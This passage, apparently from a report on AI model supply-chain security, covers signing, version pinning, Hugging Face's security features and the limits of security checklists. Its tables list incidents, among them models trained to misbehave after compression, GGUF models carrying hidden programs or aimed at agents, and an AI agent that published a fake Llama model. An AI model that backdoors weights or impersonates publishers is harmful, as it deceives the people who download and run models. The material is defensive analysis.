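Even an identical copy can be unsafe, because an attacker may have trained the original weights to misbehave after compression, as Egashira and colleagues did. Someone who honestly rebuilt the compressed model from those weights would reproduce the attack.

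### How many publishers sign, and who checks

In earlier counts, fewer than 2% of the models on Hugging Face had signed changes. Those counts predate OMS, so they may understate current use of signing. In ordinary software, *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found that 17.59% of 5.87 billion recorded code changes were signed, mostly by security-conscious or prominent developers.

Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its own catalogue, since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. A badge marks each signed model, and users can check the signature with free software. However, the instructions are to download Nvidia's certificate from the same service, so an intruder who controlled the service might replace both the model and the certificate. Users who already had a copy of the certificate would notice the change.

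Signature checking seems to lag behind signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that companies still have to set up signature checks by hand for the models their servers download. A signature protects a download only if the downloader checks it. If publishers signed the models behind half of all downloads, and a tenth of those downloads included a check, signing would protect 5% of downloads (0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05).

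*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) suggests how hubs could increase signing. It found that requiring signatures increases their number and that dedicated tools improve their quality. Getting started is the main obstacle, since maintainers who begin to sign usually continue. OpenSSF has proposed that hubs automatically sign every model at upload, using the uploader's account identity, then verify the signature and display the result.

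Automatic signing would make signatures nearly universal, but each signature would prove less. An attacker with a stolen access token would get a valid signature in the victim's name, and an impostor would get one in the impostor's own name. Automatic signing would mainly help against someone who altered a file after it was uploaded.

### Pinning

Pinning needs no cooperation from the publisher, which makes it the easiest control for a user to adopt.

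The user has to choose the right kind of version name. On Hugging Face and other services built on the version-control system Git, every change gets a long identifier calculated from its contents. A publisher can also attach a readable label, such as "v1.0", but can later move it to different files, so someone who pins to a label may get new files without knowing it. *this week in package management* (2026) describes a study in which Rapaport and colleagues found 10.2 million deleted or moved labels across 328.4 million software repositories.

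The strictest approach combines pinning a model's version with checking file hashes. *ASCENT* (2026), a project on language models that read long texts, loads every model from a fixed Hugging Face version and, for most models, also records the size and hash of each weight file. Its software hashes the files again before loading and stops if anything has changed. A complete pin would also cover custom code, configuration and chat templates, including any that come from another repository.

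### Assessing Hugging Face in late 2026

Hugging Face offers two-factor authentication, and paying organisations can require their members to use it (Hugging Face, *Advanced Security*). Organisations can also give members different roles (Hugging Face, *2024 Security Feature Highlights*). Since June 2026, publishers have been able to upload from an automated build system without storing a permanent token there (Hugging Face, *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN*, 2026).

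| Principle | Level | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Second login step available | 1 | Yes |
| Second login step required for critical publishers | 2 | No general requirement documented |
| Tokens limited to chosen repositories | 1 | Yes |
| Separate roles | 2 | Yes |
| Short-lived publishing tokens | 3 | Yes |
| Leaked tokens found and cancelled | 3 | Scans for them, but some stayed usable |
| Steps against lookalike names | 1 | Yes, through unique account names |
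| No reuse of a deleted name and version | 2 | Debatable |
| Malware detection | 2 | Yes |
| Regular security reviews | 3 | At least partly, through certification |
| Public log of events | 3 | Audit logs for organisations, but no public log documented |
| Pinning | 1 | Yes |
| Warnings about known flaws during download | 2 | None documented |

These results suggest about level 2 for authorization and level 1 for the other three tracks, with some features from higher levels. These levels are estimates because several smaller criteria, such as defences against password guessing, are hard to confirm from documentation.

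The entry on deleted names depends on how strictly one reads the principle, which forbids reusing a package's "name and version". In 2025 a stranger could register a deleted account's name but could not recreate a model's old version identifier. The hub therefore arguably complied with the wording, but that did not stop the attack that Saraf and Balassiano demonstrated.

Users can verify every file of the models Nvidia publishes in its NGC catalogue, which is rarely possible on Hugging Face. But the principles have no criterion for signing finished files. They cover build provenance, a record of how a package was built, which a signature alone doesn't provide. An assessor who used only this checklist would give NGC little credit for its best documented defence, while one who considered only signatures would rank it well above Hugging Face.

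Comparing hubs by their scanning produces yet another ranking. Digregorio and colleagues found that Kaggle, another hub open to user uploads, didn't publicly document any malware or pickle scanning. It relied mainly on isolating the online environment where people run models, which doesn't protect someone who downloads a model to a laptop.

### Which controls would have stopped which attacks

Another way to judge controls is to compare them with past cases. In this table, "isolated processing" means the company distributing the files opens uploads and runs outside tools in an environment that can't reach its keys or network. "Yes" assumes those involved were using the control properly. The entries are judgements based on published accounts.

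| Case | Pinning | Signing | Safe formats | Name retirement | Isolated processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two damaged pickles, early 2025 | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Tests with reused account names, 2025 | Yes | Yes, if users required the old owner's signature | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Yes | Perhaps | No | No | Yes |
| Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter, May 2026 | No | Only if users required OpenAI's signature | No | No | No |
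| Intrusion into Hugging Face, July 2026 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Fake Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency, from September 2026 | No | Only if users required Alibaba's signature | No | No | No |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| AI agent's fake Llama model, November 2026 | No | Only if users required Meta's signature | Probably | No | No |
| Two GGUF models with a hidden Windows program, November 2026 | Only for users of the earlier version | No | Partly | No | No |
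| Three GGUF models aimed at agents, November 2026 | No | No | No | No | No |

Pinning works well when a trusted project turns malicious, as LiteLLM did twice. In March, pinning could have kept the malicious Trivy scanner out of LiteLLM's build system and the malicious LiteLLM versions out of users' software.

These controls are less effective against impostors. Requiring the real company's signature works only if the company signs its models and the user knows which company to expect. This requirement doesn't help users of the "uncensored" GGUF models, because they knowingly chose an unofficial version from an unfamiliar account.

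Safe formats would have been only a partial defense against the two GGUF models that contained a hidden program. Safetensors would have rejected the hidden data, but the attackers could still have put a harmful instruction in a separate template file.

Counting the cells marked "yes" would be a poor way to choose between the controls. Name retirement has only one, for an attack that no criminal is known to have used, but it would be easy to implement and would remove that attack completely. The March attack on LiteLLM fills only one row, even though the package has a very large number of downloads. The table also leaves out backdoors in weights, which appear mostly in laboratory studies. None of the five controls would stop a publisher who trained a backdoor into the model from the start.

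### How assessments mislead

A checklist of a hub's security features doesn't show whether they work when needed. Hugging Face added the TruffleHog tool to its automatic scans to look for leaked passwords and tokens in every repository. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents nevertheless found 14 users' tokens, still usable, in a public dataset. Either the scan missed them or its warnings didn't lead anyone to cancel them.

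The principle on lookalike names has the same weakness. Hugging Face satisfies it because account names are unique, yet the fake Privacy Filter reached the top of the trending list under another account. Digregorio and colleagues concluded that most of the frameworks and hubs they examined address security risks "partially at best" and often leave the responsibility with users.

Assessors can avoid some of these mistakes by testing a hub directly. With the hub's permission, an assessor could upload harmless files that imitate known attacks, leave a token with no privileges in a public dataset, or delete a test account and try to register its name again. The assessor would record whether the hub detected each test and how long it took.

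Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If a hub's scanner catches all 20 of an assessor's malicious test files, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, because a scanner with that miss rate has about a 5% chance of catching 20 in a row (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The result also applies only to attacks like the test files.

A single overall security level can hide differences that matter to users. OpenSSF's *Advancing Package Repository Security Through Collaboration* (2026) reports that participants at a February 2026 meeting of package registries asked for more nuanced ways to describe security, since users range from individual developers to governments. On a model hub, a company that runs one pinned model from a well-known developer needs the hub to protect that developer's account and the stored files. A hobbyist who tries new models from the trending list depends much more on scanning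 and rankings that haven't been manipulated.

Judging a hub by the number of attacks it reports can make it look less secure when it has become more secure. Suppose a hub receives 100 malicious models in one year and finds 10 of them. The next year, with a better scanner, it receives 50 and finds 40. Reported attacks have quadrupled, but undetected ones have fallen from 90 to 10. If customers left because of the higher figure, they would be punishing the hub for improving its scanner, and other hubs would learn to look less carefully or publish less.
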